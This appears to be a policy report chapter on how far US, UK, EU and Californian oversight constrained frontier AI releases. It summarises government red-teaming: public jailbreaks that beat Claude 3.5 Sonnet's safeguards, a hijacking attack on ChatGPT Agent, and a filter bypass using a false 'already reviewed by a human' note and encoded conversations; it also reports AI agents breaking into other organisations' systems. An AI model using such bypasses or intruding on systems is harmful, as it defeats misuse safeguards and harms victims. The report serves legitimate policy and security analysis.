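The first model with published test results was the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, less than eight weeks after the agreements. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. US AISI tried public jailbreaks (inputs that make a model answer requests it should refuse), and most of them worked. UK AISI used public jailbreaks and its own, and found that users could "routinely" get round the safeguards.

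The government institutes found that the model's safeguards mostly failed, and they told Anthropic before the launch. They had no power to block the release, and Anthropic launched the model. That decision may have been reasonable. The institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness and that developers have further ways to prevent misuse. The model on its own also scored well below human experts on most of the biology questions.

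In the second joint test, the testers had access to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 for what they called a limited period before its release on 5 December 2024. They first ran trial versions of their tests on a separate set of tasks, corrected the prompts and software that were holding the model back, and ran the full set. Some problems remained, so they made more corrections and ran everything again. Experts from the National Security Agency and other federal agencies helped US AISI judge the results.

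The model they tested differed slightly from the public release. According to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), it lacked the full set of safeguards planned for the public version. It also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers, which the testers worked around. A version that handled tools better might have scored higher.

This time the institutes tested o1 in three domains: hacking, biology, and software and AI development. In each, they compared it with models already released, which were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the main scores. A hacking challenge counts as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

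| Test | Institute | o1 | Best model already on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US AISI | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges, "technical non-expert" level | UK AISI | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking challenges, "cybersecurity apprentice" level | UK AISI | 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US AISI | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 57% | 58% |

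The official summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives 36% instead of 46% for o1 at the apprentice level. By either figure, o1 did no better at that level than a model people could already buy. In biology, US AISI found o1 roughly level with the best of the other models, and UK AISI published no biology results.

o1 has a clear lead only in the first row, where it solved 18 challenges against 14. It solved three cryptography challenges that none of the other models could. There were so few challenges that the standard error on o1's score is about 8 percentage points, by the formula in the technical report. The institutes concluded that, apart from the cryptography, o1 mostly performed on a par with the other models.

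The testers shared their initial findings with OpenAI before it launched o1 and published them on 18 December, 13 days after the launch. The technical report includes a disclaimer against taking the results as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The testers called their assessment partial and preliminary, and wrote that more time and resources would have allowed clearer conclusions. So they neither cleared o1 for launch nor advised against it.

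It is hard to tell from the o1 test how a bad result would have affected the release. The model added little to what was already on the market, so the test gave OpenAI little reason to wait. An alarming score, such as in biology, would have better tested whether the arrangement could delay a release, but neither published joint test produced one.

### Fixes that the companies credit to the testers

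In January 2025 TIME judged that UK AISI had not yet proved its tests could make AI systems safer. The best evidence that the tests can do this came on 12 September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws that government testers had found and the companies had fixed. By then UK AISI had become the AI Security Institute, and US AISI had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

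OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, after launching it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security holes in the product. CAISI's team at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day.

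CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but used it to learn how the system was built and attacked the product only after release. ChatGPT Agent launched with two serious vulnerabilities, which a longer test beforehand might have caught. Because they were fixed after release, the fix had no effect on the launch.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI is more likely to have influenced a release. From May 2025 its staff attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's products to make biological weapons, including those in ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. OpenAI gave them unusually deep access, including unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse. The testers attacked repeatedly as OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. They wrote more than a dozen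 detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by training the filters further.

Anthropic gave a similar account in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Both institutes attacked several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. They found that material could get past the filters if a note falsely claimed that a human had already reviewed it. They also built a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different harmful requests, by encoding the conversation so that the filters did not recognise it. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack.

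These repairs very probably changed what the companies launched. The attacks on OpenAI's safeguards began at least two months before either product came out, and Anthropic states that testers found flaws both before and after deployment. Some of the repairs must have been in place on launch day, though neither company gives a date for each one. But they were not conditions of release, because neither institute could require any of them. Anthropic could still have launched if it had blocked only the one jailbreak and left the rest of its safeguards unchanged.

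Neither company mentions moving a launch date. OpenAI writes that UK AISI's work was not tied to any individual launch, and the two teams met about once a week from May through the release of GPT-5. Such work runs alongside a company's own preparations and need not lengthen them. The companies' silence is only weak evidence that there were no delays, since a repair could have held up a launch by a few days without anyone outside knowing. But both posts were written to show how seriously the companies take government testers, and a launch postponed because of the testing would have been their best example.

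The praise also deserves some skepticism. Hersey thought OpenAI and Anthropic were focused on building cosier relationships with the testing bodies, and a company that hopes to avoid stricter rules has an interest in showing that voluntary testing works. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed the collaborations the same day, but UK AISI has an interest in their success too. OpenAI also reports more than 5,000 hours of testing of its biological safeguards across three campaigns, so other testers might have found some of the same flaws. Still, the technical detail in both posts makes it hard to believe that the institutes contributed nothing.

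UK AISI also had reason not to press for a delay, because it needed the companies' goodwill to get access to the next model. According to TIME, officials had concluded early on that staying on good terms with the companies was more important than winning any particular argument. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told the magazine that such a relationship is hard to avoid "if you're in a purely voluntary regime".

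## Duties to report: Executive Order 14110

The testing institutes depended on companies' goodwill, but the Biden administration also imposed a compulsory reporting duty. Such a duty requires a company to give an authority certain information by a deadline, and the authority can punish it for failing to do so. A shop owner, for example, must file a tax return or risk being taken to court, but she can open a second shop without waiting for the tax office to read the return. A reporting duty restricts a release date only if the law links the two, for instance by forbidding a launch until the company has filed its report.

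Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, created a reporting duty for AI developers without any such tie.

### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them (White House, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023). The order defines these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters. They must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards to the version it sells.

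Companies had to provide information "on an ongoing basis" about:

- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them
- the results of red-teaming, and what they had done to meet safety objectives.

The duty to report red-teaming results did not at first require companies to do any red-teaming. Until NIST wrote the testing guidance that the order called for, companies had to report only the results of "any" red-teaming they had conducted on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. It is less clear whether the order would have required companies to run tests once the guidance existed.

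Under Section 4.2(b), the Commerce Department was to decide which models the duty covered. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 11.6 days. Real training runs are slower, but a company with a reportable cluster could plausibly train a reportable model on it.

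These provisions set no waiting period, require no one's consent and do not mention release. Elsewhere the order states a general policy of testing AI systems "before they are put to use", but this principle is meant to guide federal agencies and sets no deadline for companies. The reporting duty fails the trigger test because it applies to training a model, holding its weights and testing it.

### The Defense Production Act

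A president needs a statute to give orders to private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president obtain information from anyone "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" in order to administer the Act. This includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conducts by survey.

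Answering a survey is compulsory. Under the rules on its website, the Bureau of Industry and Security can subpoena a company that does not answer, and the government can then ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Anyone who wilfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. These penalties are all for not answering, so a company that reported an alarming test result could have launched the model the next day without breaking the survey rules or section 4.2.

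The legal argument for the surveys was mostly about supply. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), BIS reasoned that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software would need dual-use foundation models. To ensure that the defence industry could get them, the government had to know who was developing the models, how reliable they were and how well their makers protected them. BIS thought the answers might show a need to "stimulate development", which would be an odd reason to hold a model back. BIS also wanted to know whether developers had adequate safeguards against theft and misuse. This is closer to a release condition, but the proposal gave BIS no power to require safeguards.

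### One survey and an unfinished rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent its survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that the government had used the Act "to compel" reports, and that developers of the most powerful systems "now must share this information".

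By October 2024, companies had reported their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters to the Commerce Department, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) repeats this almost word for word. Neither statement names a company or describes a result, and BIS treats survey answers as confidential.

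So companies had to report in practice as well as on paper, but probably not on an "ongoing basis". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls the January questionnaire a "pilot survey". The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* (2024) explained that the existing rules required companies to report only when BIS issued a survey. Unless the January survey required updates, a company that began a huge training run that summer could wait for BIS to ask again before reporting it.

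In September 2024, BIS proposed to close this gap. On the 15th of January, April, July and October, companies would notify it of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they were conducting or planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, including some about red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

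The proposed deadlines were set by the calendar, regardless of when a model launched. Suppose a company trains a model from February to the end of May, tests it in June and launches it on 25 June. It gives notice in April and answers BIS's questions by mid-May, before testing begins. Its next notice is due on 15 July. If BIS sends new questions that day, the company has until 14 August, 50 days after the launch, to report the test results. BIS could have sent an extra survey in June, but the company could still have launched before answering it.

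The rule never became final. AGORA, a tracker of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). BIS had planned to add it to the federal regulations as section 702.7, but in July 2026 Part 702 still ended at section 702.6 in the government's online edition (eCFR, *Title 15*).

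President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of other Biden-era actions (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). The survey had gone out 360 days earlier. Trump also told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind or replace it where appropriate. BIS lost its instruction to collect reports from AI developers but kept its general power to send surveys, because the revocation did not change the Defense Production Act or the general survey rules.

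### Which models crossed the threshold

The research group Epoch AI estimates the computation used to train well-known models. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that xAI's Grok 3 was the first of these to exceed 10²⁶ operations. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, the month after the revocation. The table compares some of Epoch AI's estimates with the threshold.

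| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | February 2024 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 50% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 460% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 150% |

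By these figures, no frontier model released while the order was in force reached the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Even if the order had required developers to wait for approval above that threshold, it would not have applied to any of these launches.

The estimates are rough, though, because developers rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI inferred several figures from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An underestimate of that size would mean Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold, although Epoch AI also used information about Google's hardware for that estimate. It gave no figure for OpenAI's o1. BIS's September 2024 statement that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use" is hardly independent confirmation, because it cited Epoch AI's earlier data.

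If no model had crossed the threshold by October 2024, it is unclear from the official statements which models' red-team results the companies had sent to the Commerce Department. Perhaps a model still in development had crossed it, but my guess is that some companies reported on smaller models, since BIS's general power to send surveys does not depend on the order's threshold.

A model could also become reportable long before its release, because section 4.2(a) covers "ongoing or planned" training. xAI launched Grok 3 within weeks of the order's revocation, so much of the training almost certainly took place while the order was in force. The threshold in section 4.2(b) refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, which could mean only finished models. But that reading would have made the duty to report planned training nearly useless, and the administration evidently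 did not adopt it, because it collected companies' training plans. Grok 3 was therefore probably reportable in 2024, if xAI had received a survey that asked about it. Whether xAI reported it is not public, but the order left the launch date to xAI either way.

### Did the order overreach?

Republicans objected to the use of the Defense Production Act within weeks. At a hearing in December 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called this use inconsistent and concerning, as reported in Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). She noted that Biden had not used the same powers to speed up environmental permits for chip factories. Senator Mike Rounds said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) that "there's not a national emergency" on AI. The administration answered that AI posed a national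 security threat serious enough to justify using the Act.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, made the legal case in more detail, arguing that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible supply-chain and production crises, and that neither its text nor its history gave Biden the authority for some parts of the order. The argument has some force against the questions about safety tests, which have less to do with production than a survey of steel mills would. But the Act's power to collect information is broad and expressly covers studies of industry. According to The Washington Times (2024), Representative Gerry Connolly, a Democrat, thought Biden was right to act alone because "this is not a serious Congress".

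If Mercatus was right, the reporting duty lacked a proper legal basis and would also fail the test of legal force. But collecting information, even unlawfully, would not have amounted to restricting a release.

Other critics did describe the order as a form of permission. In the Cato Institute's *White House Overreach on AI*, written testimony for a March 2024 House hearing, Jennifer Huddleston warned of a "permissioned approach" and wrote that developers had to submit to government-run red-teaming. That is wrong about section 4.2, under which companies reported the results of their own tests. US AISI later obtained early access through voluntary agreements. Her warning makes more sense as a prediction that a government that collects test results will eventually want to act on them.

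Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, described the order more accurately. In the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI* (2024), she objected that developers had to tell the government if they were even considering building a new system. The order does cover companies that have only shown an intent to develop a model, although its compute threshold exempts nearly all of them.

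The reports could also have slowed development by taking up staff time. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told the same hearing that the order could stifle innovation, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Broad and Overreaching Reporting Requirements in the White House AI EO*. BIS later estimated that its quarterly reporting rule would take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of work for one person. Agencies have an interest in low estimates, but even several times as much work would be unlikely to delay a frontier model. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reports instead of quarterly ones. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a conservative group, wanted BIS to withdraw the proposal, partly because it might expose companies' trade secrets.

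### Could a report have led to a request to wait?

Even without legal power to delay a launch, the government could have used the reports to persuade a company to wait. If a company reported that its unreleased model gave useful help with a biological weapon, an official could have asked it to hold the model back. The company could lawfully have refused, but it might have agreed because it wanted government contracts, feared stricter rules, or worried about the damage to its reputation if it launched the model and someone misused it. Without the report, the official might never have known about the risk.

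At least one senior official spoke as if the reports were meant to influence releases. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said in a January 2024 interview carried by the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2024) that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". He added that the president had been very clear that "companies need to meet that bar". But the order did not define "safe", set a safety standard for release, or require companies to wait while officials read their results. Buchanan was describing an expectation, much like the British government's.

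There is no public evidence that an official acted on this expectation by asking a company to wait. The White House and Commerce Department statements of 2024 describe what companies reported, but neither they nor the proposed rule mention a request to postpone or change a launch. The lack of any mention is weaker evidence against an informal request than against a formal order, because a telephone call may leave no public record and the companies' reports are confidential. However, the order's opponents were looking for examples of overreach, and a company delayed for weeks by such a call could have given them a good one.

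## Duties that fall due at release: the EU AI Act

Several duties under the EU's AI Act fall due when a company places a model on the European market, whereas Executive Order 14110 never tied a company's reports to a model's launch date. As with food labels, no regulator has to approve the product first, but a company that hasn't met the requirements by its planned release date must either wait or break the law.

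A duty that falls due at release is a release condition even though no official has to approve the launch, because the developer cannot lawfully release the model until it has done the required work.

Some purely internal uses of a model do not count as placing it on the market. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The duties for a frontier model may therefore fall due before its public release.

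### What every provider must have ready

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official online text of the main provision, lists four duties for providers, the companies that put general-purpose models on the market:

- write technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limits
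- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have opted out of having their work mined for data
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to write the documentation or inform other companies, unless the model has systemic risk.

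The Article 53 duties pass the trigger test, which the Executive Order's reports failed. According to the Commission's calendar, reprinted in EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, companies must comply when placing a model on the market from 2 August 2025, although the article itself does not mention launch day.

These four duties concern paperwork, so a provider whose documentation records alarming test results satisfies Article 53 just as well as one with reassuring results. Outsiders can check only the training-data summary with any confidence, because the Article doesn't require the provider to publish the other three documents.

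### Additional duties above 10²⁵ operations

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the Executive Order's, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had already passed it in 2023.

The threshold may be too low. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted the EU's safety guidance for these models wrote that they had expected the rules to cover only about 5 to 15 providers. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or find other ways to identify the most advanced models.

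A provider must notify the Commission of such a model within two weeks, and can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the category and the additional duties apply, but the provider can still release it. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which sets out this procedure, contains no waiting period and does not require the Commission's consent to a release. A company that learns in January that a training run will pass the threshold in March must give notice in January, and can launch in June without having heard back.

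A further provision, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, adds four duties for these models. The provider must:

1. evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
3. report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

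The duty to mitigate risks comes closest to a rule on whether a model may be released. If a provider found that its model gave real help with a biological weapon, documenting the risk would probably not count as mitigating it. But Article 55 sets no level of risk at which a release becomes unlawful, so the provider has to make the first judgement about whether the risk is too high.

### Duties in 2025, enforcement in 2026

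A model's launch date determines when its provider must comply and when the Commission can enforce the rules.

| First placed on the EU market | Provider must comply | Commission can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026 | From launch | From 2 August 2026 |
| From 2 August 2026 | From launch | From launch |

The two-year exemption for older models, set out in Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*, gave companies a reason to release sooner. A model launched on 1 August 2025 had two years to comply, while one launched the next day had to comply immediately. If the deadline affected release dates that summer, it probably made them earlier.

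In the middle period, the AI Office could only "engage informally with providers", according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The duties therefore failed the sanction test throughout 2025 and became a binding limit only on 2 August 2026. Companies still had some reason to comply earlier, because a provider that launched without a training-data summary and still had not published one by that date could then face enforcement.

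The EU kept to this date although it postponed other parts of the Act. Amendments in 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, or until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that the AI Office could now enforce the general-purpose model rules.

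### The Code of Practice and its grace period

A company cannot tell from phrases such as "assess and mitigate" what would satisfy the Commission. A provider can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote the Code, which has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing it is voluntary.

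The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and has the most detailed rules on timing. A signatory must adopt a safety framework and confirm it at least two weeks before placing a model on the market. Before launch, it must also fully assess the model's systemic risks, and it may proceed only if it finds them acceptable. Otherwise it must keep the model off the market, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary, then add safeguards and assess the risks again.

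This resembles the Seoul pledge not to deploy a model whose risks are too high. The company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Code also requires it to justify them, include a safety margin, and explain its decision to an authority that can ask for evidence. Governments have no vote on whether the company proceeds, and its framework only has to describe whether and how their input affects that decision.

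The explanation goes into a Safety and Security Model Report. The report contains the company's reasons for finding the risks acceptable, its test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports by outside evaluators. If no outsider tested the model, the company must justify that.

The signatory must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model", but only if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory provides an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the justification for launching and any information about material changes to the wider risk landscape.

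Suppose a company finishes its risk assessment on Monday 1 June and wants to launch the next day, but its staff need another two weeks to write up the tests. It can send the interim report on 2 June, launch that day, and send the full report by about 23 June. This exception in the Code is evidently meant to keep paperwork from delaying a launch.

The risk assessment has no such exception. If it takes six weeks longer than the testing a company would have done anyway, a signatory that follows the Code launches six weeks later. A signatory that deliberately changes a model already on sale, in a way that materially undermines its earlier justification, must also finish a new assessment and update the report before offering the changed version. The two-week rule for frameworks is a smaller obstacle. A company that confirmed its framework last year can use it again, but a newcomer that confirms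 its first one on 1 March cannot launch before 15 March without departing from the Code.

### Who signed

The Commission announced 26 early signatories on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists Anthropic.

Meta refused to sign the Code, complaining that it would hold back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". The Act still applies to companies that do not sign, and they must show by other means that they meet the same duties. The European Commission also warned them to expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

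xAI took only part of the Code. It announced on 31 July that it would sign the safety and security chapter, as reported in Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). For transparency and copyright, xAI has to prove its compliance in some other way.

The Commission said that if early signatories of the Code did not carry out every commitment immediately, it would treat them as acting in good faith and help them comply. Signatories can withdraw at any time, though the legal duties remain.

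### GPT-5 and the missing summaries

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties took effect. The release was the first prominent test of the rules, and OpenAI had signed the whole Code.

The Code's schedule was very tight for this launch. To meet the two-week rule, OpenAI would have had to confirm its framework by 24 July, two weeks after the Code was published and eight days before the Commission announced the signatories. OpenAI already had a Preparedness Framework, which it may have adapted. Its Model Report was due on 7 August, or around the end of the month if it used the grace period. Because companies can send these reports through a secure channel, the public cannot tell whether OpenAI met either deadline.

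The law does require companies to publish the training-data summary. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a European digital policy think tank, looked in December for summaries of GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's new 3-series models, and found none that came close to the official template. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes the training data in one sentence that mentions public internet content, material from partners, and content that users and human trainers provide or generate. The passages for Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 are longer but similarly general.

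Open Future had campaigned for a stricter template, so it is not neutral. But it reprinted the three passages in full, and they are plainly not detailed summaries. All three companies had signed the Code, which made the omission more awkward. Open Future suspected the companies were stalling until enforcement began, each waiting for a competitor to publish first.

If OpenAI had built GPT-5 on a base model already on the European market before August 2025, it could have argued in its defence that the older model's deadline applied. Open Future does not mention OpenAI making that argument, and it is not clear that it would have worked for a product launched as a new generation.

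Far more summaries existed by the following summer. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin counted 39 on 7 August 2026 and judged that another 20 models should have had one, excluding models whose deadline is in 2027. By this count about a third were missing, although the figure is rough because some companies, such as Google, publish one summary for a whole family of models.

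The researchers assessed 38 of the summaries and gave most of them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. For example, no provider had named any of the websites it crawled, although the template includes that question. Some of the missing documents may exist, because AIAL found summaries very hard to locate. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

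OpenAI had published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. AIAL acknowledged that OpenAI might not need a separate summary for Sol if Luna is its base model and the two do not differ significantly. AIAL found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, and none from others such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Signing the Code did not reliably predict whether a company published a summary. xAI had declined the transparency chapter but had a summary for Grok by August 2026, while OpenAI, Google and Mistral had signed that chapter and launched major models without one. Approaching enforcement seems a more likely reason for the increase in summaries, though companies may also have needed a year to prepare.

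The law made the summary a condition of release, but OpenAI, Google and Mistral did not treat it as one. They had not published summaries when they launched GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3, so the missing documents cannot have delayed those releases.

### The power to restrict or recall a model

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had much stronger powers to respond. It can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to correct a breach. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

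The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with €20 billion in annual sales, that is €600 million. But 3% of turnover is only about 11 days of sales, so a company might decide that an early launch was worth the fine.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses risks a fine. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding.

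This amounts to the power to issue a stop order, the Act's strongest power over releases, but companies can still launch without prior approval. The wording mainly fits models already on sale. "Restrict the making available" might also cover a model about to launch, which the Commission could know about from the provider's notification, but this reading is untested.

The AI Office planned to use such powers sparingly. The European Commission called technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice" and said they would continue after August 2026, with the formal powers kept for cases where talks were not enough.

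The AI Office soon issued its first requests for information, on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), published on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency and were aimed particularly at companies that had not published training-data summaries or had stayed out of earlier talks.

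The safety questions came after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems over the summer. On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission whether the Act gave it any way to respond. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". A month later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed that the AI Office had sent both companies requests covering security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report.

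Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, noted that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports a narrow reading, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A broader reading is supported by Article 55, which requires providers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and by the exemption for internal use, which does not extend to models with systemic risk. If the narrow reading prevails, the AI Office will have little power over a dangerous model until its developer places it on the market.

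By early December 2026, the AI Office appears to have gone no further than requesting information. Neither Mätzler, writing on 2 December, nor the earlier reports mention a fine, a restriction or a recall under these rules. The threat of a recall can still influence a company planning its next launch, but no known release had yet changed because of such a threat.

### Companies' complaints about European delays

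Technology companies increasingly name EU regulation as the main reason for launching late in Europe. But EU regulation includes several laws, and the AI Act's duties for models do not explain many of the delays well. Anthropic did not offer Claude 3 Opus to European web users until late spring 2024, which was still before the Act entered into force. OpenAI held back Advanced Voice Mode in Europe that autumn, almost a year before the model duties applied.

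The Act gave models launched before August 2025 two extra years to comply. A company might reasonably have worried before then about what the Act would require, because the guidance was unfinished, but holding back a model would have been an odd response. Meta's complaint that the Code restricts innovation is about the burden of the rules and doesn't show that any particular model came out late.

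The duties apply from the first time a model becomes available in the EU through any channel, so they cannot explain a common kind of delay, in which a developer opens its API to European customers on the first day and brings its chatbot there two months later. The Act's rules for AI systems, as opposed to models, might explain such a delay. The Act has banned certain AI practices since February 2025, and a voice or image feature could fall under a ban even when the model behind it is lawful.

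The strongest evidence of a delay caused by the Act would be a model launched after August 2025 that reached every European channel late, from a developer that could point to unfinished risk assessments and had the AI Office's confirmation. No such case has come to light, and the GovAI study of European launch dates points mainly to data protection law. The Act may also have caused delays that a regional comparison would not reveal, because a developer that lengthened its safety testing to comply might have launched later everywhere. But the developers best placed to report such delays released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 without even the one document that the public could check.

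## California: a vetoed ban on unsafe release and a later duty to publish

The EU's AI Act sets no level of risk at which a release becomes unlawful. California's legislature tried to set one in August 2024 by passing SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that were too dangerous. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish safety information.

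A ban on unsafe release limits a company far more than a duty to publish, because the latter still lets it release an unsafe model as long as it discloses the required safety information.

### What SB 1047 would have banned

The central clause of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred developers from making a covered model available for commercial or public use "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". It would also have barred them from using such a model internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

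The bill defined critical harm as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
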